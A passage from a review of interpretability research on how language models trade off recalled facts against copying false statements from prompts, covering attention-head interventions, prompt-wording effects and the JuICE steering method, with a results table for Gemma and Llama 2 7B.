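Ortu and colleagues' method worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads that most favoured the true answer, the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer had a similarly small effect. The competition between the two answers may involve more heads in Llama, or the method may fail to find the important ones.

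*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) changed the prompts instead of the heads, in 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. When a prompt made a false statement about a capital and continued with a question, Qwen3 14B never favoured the true capital. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words about another country, it favoured the true capital 95% of the time. The balance between recall and copying in a model therefore depends on the prompt's wording, and a head that seems decisive with one wording may matter little with another.

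In Pythia models, stating the false capital twice raised the share of false answers to between 85% and 97%. Induction could explain this, because the repetition gives the model another match to copy from. Pythia 2.8B favoured the false answer 92.5% of the time when 128 tokens about plant cells separated the false statement from the question, but only 40.7% of the time when those tokens came before the statement. Fouilhé and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a simple account in which induction heads favour recent text. But the basic induction circuit matches content regardless of distance, so the result is stronger evidence against a preference for recent text than against induction itself.

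*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives behavioural evidence that following a false claim differs from mechanical copying. In the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia families, the largest models were four times as resistant to false claims as the smallest, but twice as likely to copy irrelevant tokens. If one mechanism controlled both behaviours, following false claims and copying irrelevant tokens should have increased or decreased together. The result doesn't show which components are responsible, and better recall could account for much of the resistance.

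Larger models also sometimes follow a prompt that contradicts a stored fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single false source at least 94% of the time.

### Adjusting recall and copying separately

Li and colleagues developed JuICE, a method that accounts for heads whose roles change. It selects only heads whose adjustment helps, or at least does no harm, on every kind of prompt in a small sample. It then runs the model twice, saving the selected heads' outputs in the first run and adding or subtracting scaled copies of them in the second.

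The two-layer example shows why this can work better than removal. In the first run, the layer 2 head promotes "London". In the second run, subtracting the layer 1 head's output stops induction, so the layer 2 head promotes "Warsaw". Subtracting the layer 2 head's saved output from the first run then lowers "London" but leaves "Warsaw" in place.

The table shows how often models gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact, in percent:

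| Model | Method | No false statement | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma | Jin and colleagues' removal | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Jin and colleagues' removal | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

Results on prompts without a false statement are the most useful test of separability, because they show whether weakening copying also damages recall. Removing context heads lowered ordinary recall by 17 percentage points in Gemma but did little damage in Llama 2 7B, where it also worked as well as JuICE against a single false sentence. JuICE preserved ordinary recall in both models and also worked against false passages.

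JuICE can also make models rely more on the prompt. On five datasets where the prompt determined the right answer, it raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy from 34.9% to 66.6%, while removing heads raised it to 51.9%. So researchers can make a model rely more on either the prompt or stored facts, and can reduce copying with almost no loss of ordinary recall, even though few heads have a fixed role.

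This control is still limited to choosing between sources. A model that ignores false statements in a prompt would also need to accept corrections newer than its training data, such as the winner of a recent World Cup. But in Campregher and colleagues' experiment, strengthening the heads that suppressed false answers also suppressed true ones.
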